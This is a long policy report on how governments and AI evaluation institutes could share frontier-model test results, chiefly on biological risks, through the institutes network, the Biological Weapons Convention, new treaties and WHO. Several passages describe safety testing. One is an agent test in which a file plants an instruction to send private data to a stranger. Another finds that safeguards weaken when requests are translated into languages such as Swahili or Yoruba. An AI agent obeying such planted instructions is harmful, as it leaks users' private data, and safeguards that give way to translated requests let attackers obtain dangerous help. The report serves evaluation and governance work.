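Besides the members already mentioned, the network includes Australia, Canada, France and South Korea. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have created institutes since the launch, according to CEPA, and India has one at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The last five countries were not on the list of ten members that the British institute gave in July 2026.

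Britain became the network's coordinator when the network changed its name in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name replaces "safety" with measurement and science. Governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to measure it, so the focus on measurement may help keep the United States in the network. But it also moves the group further from deciding what to do about a bad result.

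Members have carried out three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which was run on one model in 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept". The United States isn't listed as a participant in the other two.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways to get round safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

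Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned that a request was harmful but still gave some of the instructions, which an institute would have missed if it had only counted warnings.

These results came from one run per language and only a few human graders. The network also didn't say which model got which score, even though anyone can download both. That made the exercise less useful to a ministry choosing between the models, but the main purpose was always to improve the methods.

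The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. In one kind of task, an agent had to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the harmless part and ignored the instruction, and failed if it refused the whole task. Another institute might reasonably count that refusal as safe and report a different score for the same behaviour. Institutes have to settle such questions before they can use each other's results.

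The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking evaluations in the third test. Its membership complicates more sensitive exchanges, because the Office can start an investigation that ends in a fine. A developer that gives a British tester confidential access may not want the findings to reach a European regulator. Members would need to agree in advance whether the Office could use a shared finding as evidence.

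None of the published joint tests was about biology, and nothing suggests that any involved an unreleased model. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 the members discussed how much to reveal. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal to be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but to withhold dangerous datasets and ways of getting round safeguards. That would let institutes compare their work, but they would still need a separate, private channel for the most urgent findings.

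### Telling a rival about a danger

Suppose an American institute finds that a model can help redesign a virus so that existing vaccines no longer work. If the United States warned China, Chinese health authorities could prepare, but a weapons laboratory could take the warning as evidence that the approach is worth trying. The American government can't be sure that only the health authorities would read the warning, which would also reveal how capable American models are.

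Governments have more reason to share test results with a rival for some dangers than for others. They regularly hack each other, so a finding about a new hacking skill is valuable to an attacker. A contagious virus could spread back to the country that released it, so rivals share an interest in preventing one. That interest is weaker for a toxin, which doesn't spread. Bradley told CEPA that governments might warn even China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

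The rival also has to believe the warning. Chinese officials might suspect the Americans of trying to slow down a competitor, especially as the American agency has published detailed criticism mainly of Chinese models. They would have more reason to believe a result they could reproduce, so the Americans could send a harmless test for the Chinese to run on their own models.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has started a similar effort with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Their working group on biological evaluations brings together experts from organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States, with technical advice from SecureBio. The group compares methods that evaluators have already published, so no member has to reveal secrets.

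The group plans to agree on shared terms and on the minimum that every evaluation report should contain. It will also examine when results from different systems are comparable, and separate what a test shows about a model's abilities from what it suggests about the risk of an attack. For example, if a Chinese developer reports that its model can't help with a dangerous virus, foreign readers need to know whether the testers used a version that refuses such questions, and a common reporting form would include that information.

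The group can't replace an exchange of findings. Its members are experts from organisations that run or develop evaluations, and they will publish their conclusions, so it is the wrong place to reveal an unfixed weakness. But they are agreeing on terms that governments would need in an emergency, while nobody has to admit to a problem.

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By early December, neither government had publicly described any exchange of test results under this arrangement. The incident channel would mostly carry reports of problems that had already occurred, whereas the February proposal is about warnings before release.

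Few other countries seem better prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found particularly clear gaps in exchanging information about risks across borders and in practising for emergencies. Its contributors came from Chinese companies and from several other countries. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed secret arrangements, though a secret arrangement between two intelligence services is little help to a health ministry outside it.

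### Countries without a strong institute

Most governments have to deal with models made by foreign companies that they can't license or tax. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU. Sixteen had rules or guidance in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

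These governments still control how people use a model in their countries. They can tell hospitals not to connect it to laboratory equipment, refuse to buy it for schools, or tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A summary is enough for these decisions if it includes the model version, the ability that has crossed a threshold, and how sure the testers are.

A government with a few trained staff could also ask to send someone to work at a larger institute, or to run its own questions through that institute's access to a model if the developer agreed. It needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of this kind that took about two hours on one consumer computer.

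The researchers gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. It produced no unsafe answers in English, but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the English rate had also been 9.3%, the chance of 75 safe answers would have been less than one in a thousand. But machines did both the translating and the grading, and a small grading model may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. The test is good evidence of a gap between English and the other languages in that model, but not of the gap's exact size or of how newer models behave.

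A gap like this also matters to the country that ran the English test. Someone in London can translate a request into Swahili and translate the answer back, so a British institute that tested only in English could overestimate how well the safeguards work against attackers in Britain. A weaker safeguard doesn't always mean more useful help, because answers in less widely used languages are sometimes worse. Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Checking both the safeguard and the quality of the answer requires people who know the language.

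Countries with small institutes therefore have something to offer in return for results, but so far they have had little say in the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes Kenya's role in the second joint test as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but they didn't choose the models or the measures and had no documented right to repeat the test. Kenya had slightly more influence on the third test because it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

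Differences between institutions can matter as much as language. In the February session that Digital Watch recorded, the biosecurity specialist doubted that imported rules would work in poorly staffed Indian laboratories and said that many scientists don't realise what a biological design tool could reveal. The specialist wanted more domestic testers, and review panels that understand both AI and biosafety.

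A panellist from the institute in Madras said that leading models failed on more than 20 to 30% of the risks in the Southeast Asian safety benchmark. The panellist also announced a network for trustworthy AI in the global South and a shared "safety commons", which would help countries test models for their own conditions. The commons was still one or two years away, so it is too early to know whether it will give poorer countries useful tests or only more guidance.

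### Accepting another country's test

Developers would struggle to keep up if every country tested every model from scratch. If each of the network's ten members took the 20 working days suggested in the EU's code of practice, testing a single model one member at a time would take 200 working days, far longer than the usual gap between a leading laboratory's releases. If the members tested at the same time, the developer would have to support ten teams at once.

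Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test as if its own institute had done it, would avoid much of this repetition. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has used a similar system for chemicals since 1981. Participating governments must accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories follow the agreed test methods and quality rules, but they can still reach different decisions about the chemical. India, Brazil and several other countries outside the OECD also take part.

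The same separation between measuring and deciding would suit AI. Japan could accept a British measurement of what a model can do, but still decide that the model was too risky for Japanese hospitals. The agreement would have to name the version of the model, the languages and the kind of access, so that nobody mistook an English-language test for one that applied worldwide. Japan could then spend its time on tests in Japanese.

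An agreement to recognize other institutes' results could currently cover only a small part of a biology evaluation, because the network's guidance addresses only automated tests. Without proficiency tests, a government that accepted all the members' findings would be relying on their reputations. It would be safer to start with a few automated tests, have a second institute repeat some of them, and add harder tests as the institutes show that they get similar results.

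Neighbouring countries could also share a testing centre. A centre for Southeast Asia could pay for secure computers and a few virologists that Laos or Cambodia would struggle to afford alone, and developers would deal with a single organisation. Singapore already does some of this work, since it ran the network's second test in all ten languages and released the datasets. But a centre in Singapore might put Singapore's concerns first, and the smaller members could end up grading answers, as Kenya did. To prevent that, each member would need the right to propose tests, see the results for its own languages and ask for tests to be repeated.

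The members would also have to agree ahead of time on who receives urgent warnings. The panellist from AI Safety Asia told the February session that incompatible standards and laws had led Southeast Asian governments to hold back disease data during the COVID-19 pandemic, and proposed negotiating legal protection for emergency sharing in advance. The centre's contracts with developers would need a clause protecting the emergency sharing of AI findings, so that its staff could warn every member's health ministry on the day they found a serious weakness.

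## Linking an institute to the Biological Weapons Convention or a new AI treaty

A regional testing centre can promise warnings only to its own members. A link to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the panellist in New Delhi suggested, would reach much further, because almost 190 states belong to it, including the United States, China and Russia. But anything an institute told all the members would also reach governments that others suspect of having biological weapons programmes. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of this in its compliance reports, and both deny it.

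### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins in types or amounts that no peaceful purpose could justify. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of germs and toxins, it already covers a virus designed with AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't clearly cover AI models, which aren't germs, toxins or weapons. Article IV requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. A lawyer could argue that a government violates Article IV if it knowingly lets a company release a model that teaches people how to make them. However, the article mentions no tests or thresholds, so a government could equally argue that its ordinary criminal law is enough.

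A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, alleging that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were doing illegal military work. The consultations did not resolve the dispute, and in the Security Council only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Permanent members can veto an inquiry into themselves, so a complaint about an American or Chinese model would probably not lead to one.

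Members of the Convention are supposed to report every year on their high-security laboratories and their research into defences against biological weapons. Only about half do so, and nobody checks the reports. The Convention's support unit has about four staff, compared with roughly 500 at the OPCW, its chemical counterpart. The unit organises meetings and circulates documents. It has no inspectors, laboratories or AI testers, and would have trouble storing an institute's most sensitive findings safely.

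### The protocol that failed

A ban can achieve little without checks. The Soviet Union joined the Convention while building a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have required them to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. A new organisation would have carried out the checks.

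The negotiators spent a lot of time on secrecy, because inspectors might see a drug company's production methods or a country's defences against disease. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduced the draft rules as they stood in February 2000. Governments had settled most of the wording, and only four passages in the main article and six in its annex were still in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they haven't agreed.

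Many of the rules resembled the OPCW's. A state could have refused to let a particular employee see its secrets. The organisation would have kept, for ten years, a record of everyone who opened a confidential file. Where possible, it would have stored information in a form that didn't identify the facility. An AI institute could do the same by filing reports under a code number instead of the model's name.

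Other parts of the draft would work badly for AI. A state could have classified any information that referred to it, even information it hadn't supplied, and the organisation would have had to respect that decision. Under such a rule, the American government could classify a Kenyan institute's finding about an American model. Publication would also have needed the consent of both the state that supplied the information and the state it concerned.

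Staff would have needed the director's permission to give a talk or publish an article about the organisation's work, and their duty of secrecy would have lasted for life. If someone broke the rules, governments would have had 60 days (about the time between a leading AI laboratory's model releases) to settle the matter before any of them could take it to a special commission.

One remaining disagreement was about what other governments would see. The bracketed text said that staff would, if necessary, remove everything confidential from reports of visits and investigations before sending them to members. That would have protected companies, but it might also have removed the evidence members needed to judge whether a state had cheated.

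Pearson and Sims saw "a clear political will" to finish the protocol before the Convention's 2001 review conference. That July, the United States rejected the whole draft. Its negotiator said the protocol would not make it easier to catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. In September, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Critics suspected the government had wanted to keep inspectors away from this work. At the review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

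Better confidentiality rules probably wouldn't have saved the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, since governments had already agreed on most of them. The United States objected that inspections would expose secrets without catching anyone. Anyone designing an AI treaty will have to answer both objections.

### Attempts to repair the Convention since 2022

Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group's remit includes compliance and verification, but it has made most progress on two less controversial ideas. One is a fund and coordination system to help poorer members use biology peacefully. The other is a standing process through which experts could advise members on scientific developments such as AI.

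The group came close to agreeing on both in December 2024 but failed, and observers mainly blamed Russian objections. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The group can continue until the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. There was no public sign of an agreement by early December 2026.

The United States made a more ambitious offer in September 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how the system would work. More than a year later, there is no public sign of a draft text or a working system.

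AI could help detect violations by comparing members' annual reports with scientific papers, customs records and satellite photographs, and flagging discrepancies. But serious violations are rare, so searching for them produces many false alarms. Suppose five of 10,000 laboratories are breaking the rules, and a system catches 95% of violators but wrongly flags 2% of innocent laboratories. It would flag about five guilty laboratories and 200 innocent ones. Unless the false-alarm rate were extremely low, someone would have to visit the flagged sites to find the real violations, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do that.

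### Four possible links

An institute can have some connection with the Convention without waiting for inspections. At least four links are possible, and each requires more of governments than the one above it in the table.

| Link | Legal step | Information that would flow | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice to members | A consensus decision at a meeting of the Convention | General findings, without methods or usually model names | Any member |
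| National contact points | A decision by each government | Urgent warnings, questions and replies | A government that won't take part, or the original owner of a finding |
| Roster of designated evaluators | A UN General Assembly resolution, or an agreement between willing states | A full report to whoever requested the test, and a summary to others | The developer or its home government, by refusing access |
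| Compulsory notice or inspection | A protocol or new treaty, which each state must ratify | Notice of dangerous models, test results and possibly internal records | Any state, by staying out; within the Convention, any member |

The idea of giving advice has support from organisations in countries that seldom agree. The non-profit INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts that it runs with the Center for a New American Security. Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including INHR itself, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University and a military think tank in India. None of them speaks for a government, and some participants in the dialogue may disagree with parts of the text.

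In recommendation 17, INHR asks governments to consider a process that would give the Convention's members scientific support on weapons risks from AI and other new technologies. An AI institute could contribute by sending experts or writing an annual report, and governments without an institute would gain the most. Because the Convention has so many members, including suspected violators, the report would have to stay general. The institute could write that models have become better at helping beginners with laboratory problems, but could not name the virus involved or explain how to get the help.

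Institutes can do some of this without a formal decision. INHR's working group met experts in Geneva around the Convention's 2025 meetings, and an institute could also brief diplomats there. But an informal briefing reaches only the people who attend, and the institute decides what to tell them. A standing process could require a regular report and let members ask for more.

Contact points are for news that can't wait for a meeting. Under recommendation 19, each government would name one authoritative body to discuss AI and biology with other governments. Recommendation 13 calls for a domestic body to connect the country's security services, health agencies and AI institute. A government needs both functions, because a foreign ministry that receives a warning can't act on it without knowing which virologist to call.

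Members of the Convention already name contact points for its ordinary business, so they could add someone who understands AI without changing the treaty. Two willing governments could start immediately, and no third country could block them. The sender of a warning would choose who receives it and how much to tell each recipient. It might tell Indonesia which family of viruses is involved, but send a suspected violator only a general notice.

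That freedom could also leave some countries out. Recommendation 20 would make information-sharing about threats from AI and biology permanent, partly to support counter-terrorism. Intelligence services do much of the world's counter-terrorism work, and they tend to share with old allies. Governments could agree to send every contact point a minimum warning, with further details at the sender's discretion.

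### Borrowing from the UN's investigators

The roster has a precedent outside the Convention. If a UN member reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons, the Secretary-General can start an investigation without waiting for the Security Council. The General Assembly asked for this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a list, and the Secretary-General picks a team from it.

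In 2013 a UN team with specialists from the OPCW and the World Health Organization used the mechanism in Syria and confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Nobody has yet used it to investigate an alleged biological attack. The biological laboratories that governments nominate for it also undergo less thorough examination than the OPCW's designated laboratories. Several governments have paid for practice samples and training exercises, but a nomination mainly shows that a government is willing to put a laboratory forward.

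Governments could make a similar list of AI evaluators and let the Secretary-General, or any state worried about a model, request a test. As with the OPCW's laboratories, evaluators should have to pass an examination to join the list, and at least two countries' evaluators should carry out each test.

The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, so no single state could block a request for a roster of evaluators. But a vote can't give those evaluators access to a closed model. In Syria, the investigators needed the government's permission to enter, and AI evaluators would need the developer's cooperation and probably that of its home government. The UN mechanism also begins after an alleged attack, whereas an institute would test models before release. At first, a roster would be most useful for testing open-weight models, which anyone can test, and for checking another evaluator's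 disputed result.

Compulsory notice is the weakest obligation that would even partly solve the access problem. A government would have to tell a treaty body when a model on its territory crossed an agreed capability threshold, and send a summary of the test. Inspection would go further and let outsiders see the records or repeat the test. Both would need a treaty, since a state's duties under international law generally depend on its consent. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would normally have to approve the treaty.

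In Recommendation 18, INHR suggests only that governments hold talks to "investigate international agreements, institutions, or other international measures". That caution probably helped the recommendations attract endorsements from the United States, China and Russia.

### Proposals for a separate AI treaty

The Convention's consensus rule is a good reason to negotiate a new treaty instead. Willing states could agree on one without the consent of every Convention member, and it could cover hacking and loss of control as well as biology. But they would have to recruit members and find money and staff for it.

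In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

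This plan has the advantage of using institutes that already exist. But the present network mostly compares test methods, and its members' governments would have to let a group of foreign officials stop a domestic company. The treaty would also need a definition of "unacceptable" that the institutes could apply under pressure, and national governments have not produced one.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, published a much stricter draft agreement the same year. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a general-purpose model belongs in its highest risk group. A technical body would oversee the rules and give the parties summaries of tests. Few governments are likely to accept the ban, but the summaries would be easier to adopt separately.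 As in the February proposal, members would learn the results, but not every member would receive the dangerous details.

Another group of proposals is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need a similar body with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency that would mostly check national regulators. Under this plan, a developer would deal mainly with its own government, and foreign inspectors would see fewer of its secrets. But a government determined to protect its leading company could run a lenient regulator and give the agency paperwork that makes its oversight look strict.

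### The calls of 2026

By late 2026, heads of government were cautiously discussing an international body. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They called on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has trusted evaluation. They also called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

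News reports disagree about how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names but represents 20 countries plus the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives a total of 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a total of 21 countries plus the Commission. The appeal was open to new signatures, so another country may have joined overnight, or someone may have counted Finland twice.

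Which countries are missing matters more than the exact number that signed. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa are among the signatories, but American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models. The appeal is not a treaty and doesn't oblige anyone to test anything. It also doesn't mention biological weapons, so it leaves open whether a new institution would work with the Convention.

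Some of the absent governments signed a different text in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with biological and chemical misuse among its priorities. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository.

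That would provide the public tier of results in the February proposal. For sensitive findings, the signatories said only that better incident reporting would be valuable and that they would explore whether a new mechanism could help. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so the declaration gives evaluators no access they couldn't already negotiate. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are not among the signatories.

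At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a more permanent arrangement, urging governments to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said countries needed credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

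A framework can be much weaker than a treaty, and Guterres didn't say this one should have inspectors. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year timetable.

Britain may have the next opportunity. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of his ministers sounded less ambitious on 28 September when answering a House of Lords question about international regulation of superintelligent AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described cooperation between institutes and Britain's role in the international network but didn't mention a treaty.

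A parliamentary inquiry may push the government to be more specific. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. In November the committee called for evidence on a global convention, one of five measures it thinks may be needed together. The committee can question ministers and publish recommendations, but only the government can negotiate a treaty.

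### What inspectors could count

Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, fields where makers have to answer for what they build. People who want inspections most often use the nuclear comparison.

IAEA inspectors do a kind of bookkeeping. They take the amount of nuclear material at the start of a period, *B*, add what arrived, *R*, subtract what left, *S*, and compare the result with what they measure at the end, *E*:

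missing material = (*B* + *R* − *S*) − *E*

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105. If inspectors find 104.4, they have to decide whether the missing 0.6 kilograms is a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, so the inspectors know what size of loss matters most.

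This bookkeeping fails for germs because they grow. Someone can take a drop from a flask without leaving a measurable gap, and a single bacterium that divides every 30 minutes could in theory become about 280 trillion (2^48) in a day. The bookkeeping also fails for AI models, because copying a model leaves the original file in place and the records would still balance after a theft.

Chemical weapons are easier to count than germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals and requires states to declare plants that handle more than set amounts. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But a few grams of nerve agent are enough for an assassination, and inspectors can easily miss them. Inspections under the treaty are better at finding an arsenal than a small secret supply, and a dangerous biological design is more like the small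 supply.

Supporters of an AI treaty reply that inspectors can count computer chips instead. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of pieces of training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of data needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is well above every threshold mentioned so far, and few organisations could afford it.

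A specialist biological model might have a billion parameters and train on 100 billion pieces of data. Training it would take only about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the limit in the strict draft treaty. Eight rented advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could finish the training in about 52 hours, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice so few chips.

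Counting chips could therefore help with the strongest general-purpose models but would miss many biological tools. Governments have a better chance of controlling the use of those tools at the step where a design is physically made. INHR recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA check both their customers and the sequences they order. An institute could support those checks without inspecting the tools' developers, by telling DNA companies what kinds of designs new tools can produce.

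### Why the leading states might refuse

The nuclear comparison has a political weakness as well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI treaty that worked this way would be of little use, because the most dangerous models are likely to appear in the countries with the most reason to keep inspectors out.

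The United States and China also have more to hide in AI than in an ordinary industry. Companies in both countries want to protect their training methods, and both militaries use AI. An inspector could learn about those methods and military uses, and a report on how a model fails could help a foreign intelligence service attack it. The White House asked developers in September to delay access even for Britain, one of the United States' closest allies, so it would presumably be much less willing to let in a body with Chinese staff.

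The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China has not had to decide whether to admit inspectors, which is harder than supporting oversight in principle. For now, though, the American position is the clearer obstacle.

Supporters reasonably argue that imperfect verification can still deter cheating if a government thinks it will probably be caught eventually. If each inspection independently has a 30% chance of finding a violation, five inspections have about an 83% chance of finding it (1 − 0.7^5). But this works only if the inspectors visit the right places, since five visits to a declared data centre won't find a biological model on an undeclared computer.

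Like AI companies, American chemical manufacturers had trade secrets, but they supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped work out its inspection rules. Inspectors can follow agreed routes and look at covered equipment without learning the whole production method. For AI, secure hardware could run an agreed test without showing inspectors the model. This wouldn't satisfy an army that wants to keep a model's existence secret, so a first treaty would probably have to leave out military systems.

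The nuclear treaty also offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. An AI treaty could offer computing power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips for countries that can't afford their own, and access to a pool could depend on taking part in testing. This offer would attract many poorer countries, but not the United States or China, which already have the chips.

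Those two would need a different reason to join, probably that each wants to know about the other's most dangerous models. A treaty limited to notice could begin by requiring only that a government tell the others within a few days if a test shows that a model from its country gives substantial help with a contagious biological weapon. Inspectors would never enter a laboratory, and the notice could leave out the method. A government could break the rule by staying silent, but an independent evaluator or a whistleblower might expose it, a greater risk than it faces today. Britain could propose such a text to the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and India. The G20 can't make it law, but its members could agree to the wording and start sending notices before anyone ratified a treaty.

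## Linking an institute to the World Health Organization

The panellist in New Delhi also suggested linking an institute to WHO, the UN's health agency, which already has a channel to the people who buy vaccines and run hospitals in nearly every country. A warning passed between diplomats or intelligence services may never reach those people. However, WHO's rules are about disease, and an AI test can reveal a danger long before anyone falls ill.

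### How WHO passes on a warning

The channel to WHO is based on the legally binding International Health Regulations. According to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), the regulations have 196 parties, including all 194 WHO members. Each party names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

The current rules are in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). When health officials learn of a possible problem in their country, they ask four questions:

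1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Countries are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a warning should reach WHO in about three days. A government must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, without applying the questions.

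WHO uses the information to assess the danger and offer help. Unless the government agrees, WHO can't generally share it with other countries until one of four things happens:

- WHO declares an international emergency.
- WHO confirms that the disease has spread across borders.
- There is evidence that measures to contain it will probably fail, or that the country can't carry them out.
- The movement of people or goods calls for immediate international measures.

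WHO then confidentially sends governments the information they need to respond. It can also inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need a reliable account. It posts confidential notices on a secure website for focal points and public ones in its *Disease Outbreak News*.

This system depends heavily on governments' honesty. In the Regulations, "verification" means that the government itself confirms what is happening, whereas in arms control it usually means that someone else checks the government's claims. WHO can send a team only if the government accepts one. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China replied on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours, and WHO alerted all its members on 5 January.

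### Following a finding through the rules

Suppose a university plans to release Plover, a hypothetical biological AI model. An institute tests it and finds that it appears to make a dangerous virus easier to produce, though nobody has made the virus. The institute can tell the national focal point, whose job includes collecting information from other government departments.

Officials then have to decide whether the finding is an "event", which the Regulations define as a case of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The more natural reading is that it is not, and that they therefore have no duty to notify WHO. The rest of the text concerns infections, contaminated goods and animals that carry disease, and somebody would still have to get hold of Plover, decide to misuse it and succeed in a laboratory before it could cause disease. A lawyer could argue that Plover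 fits the definition anyway, because a model that makes a virus easier to produce creates a potential for disease.

| What has happened | Do the present rules apply? |
|---|---|
| The institute has found the ability, but nobody has misused the model | Probably not, though the government may tell WHO anyway |
| Police find someone making the virus with the model's help, and nothing has escaped | Arguably, because the virus now exists |
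| The virus escapes, but hospitals have seen no cases | Yes; the guidance covers serious hazards with few or no cases |
| Hospitals see a cluster of unexplained severe respiratory disease | Yes; officials must answer the four questions |

The February proposal covers only the first row. A government in that position could still consult WHO. Since the 2024 amendments, governments "should" do so when they lack the information to answer the four questions; the earlier wording was "may". This duty, too, refers to events, but WHO would be unlikely to refuse a ministry that wanted advice about Plover.

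However, none of the four conditions for sharing the information fits a model that nobody has misused. The government could refuse consent to protect the university or its own reputation, and the warning would then stay at WHO's headquarters in Geneva.

The rules help even less with a foreign model. Governments must report a risk they find abroad only if it shows up in infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods that cross a border. The Regulations define goods as tangible products, so a downloaded model doesn't count.

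A worried researcher could also write to WHO directly. WHO would have to ask the government concerned for confirmation before acting, and it may keep the researcher's identity from member states only if it has a good reason.

### Getting the warning past Geneva

The easiest fix would be for willing governments to promise to consult WHO whenever their institute finds a serious biological danger in a model, and to agree in advance that WHO may send a summary to every focal point. This is a suggestion that no government has adopted. It would not require amending the Regulations, which already let WHO share such information with the government's consent.

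These governments would need a different test, because the current questions are about outbreaks. They could ask whether misuse of the model could cause serious harm, whether the model adds much to what people can already do, whether people in other countries can get it, and whether existing vaccines or treatments would fail. They would send a warning if the answer was yes to both of the first two questions and at least one of the others.

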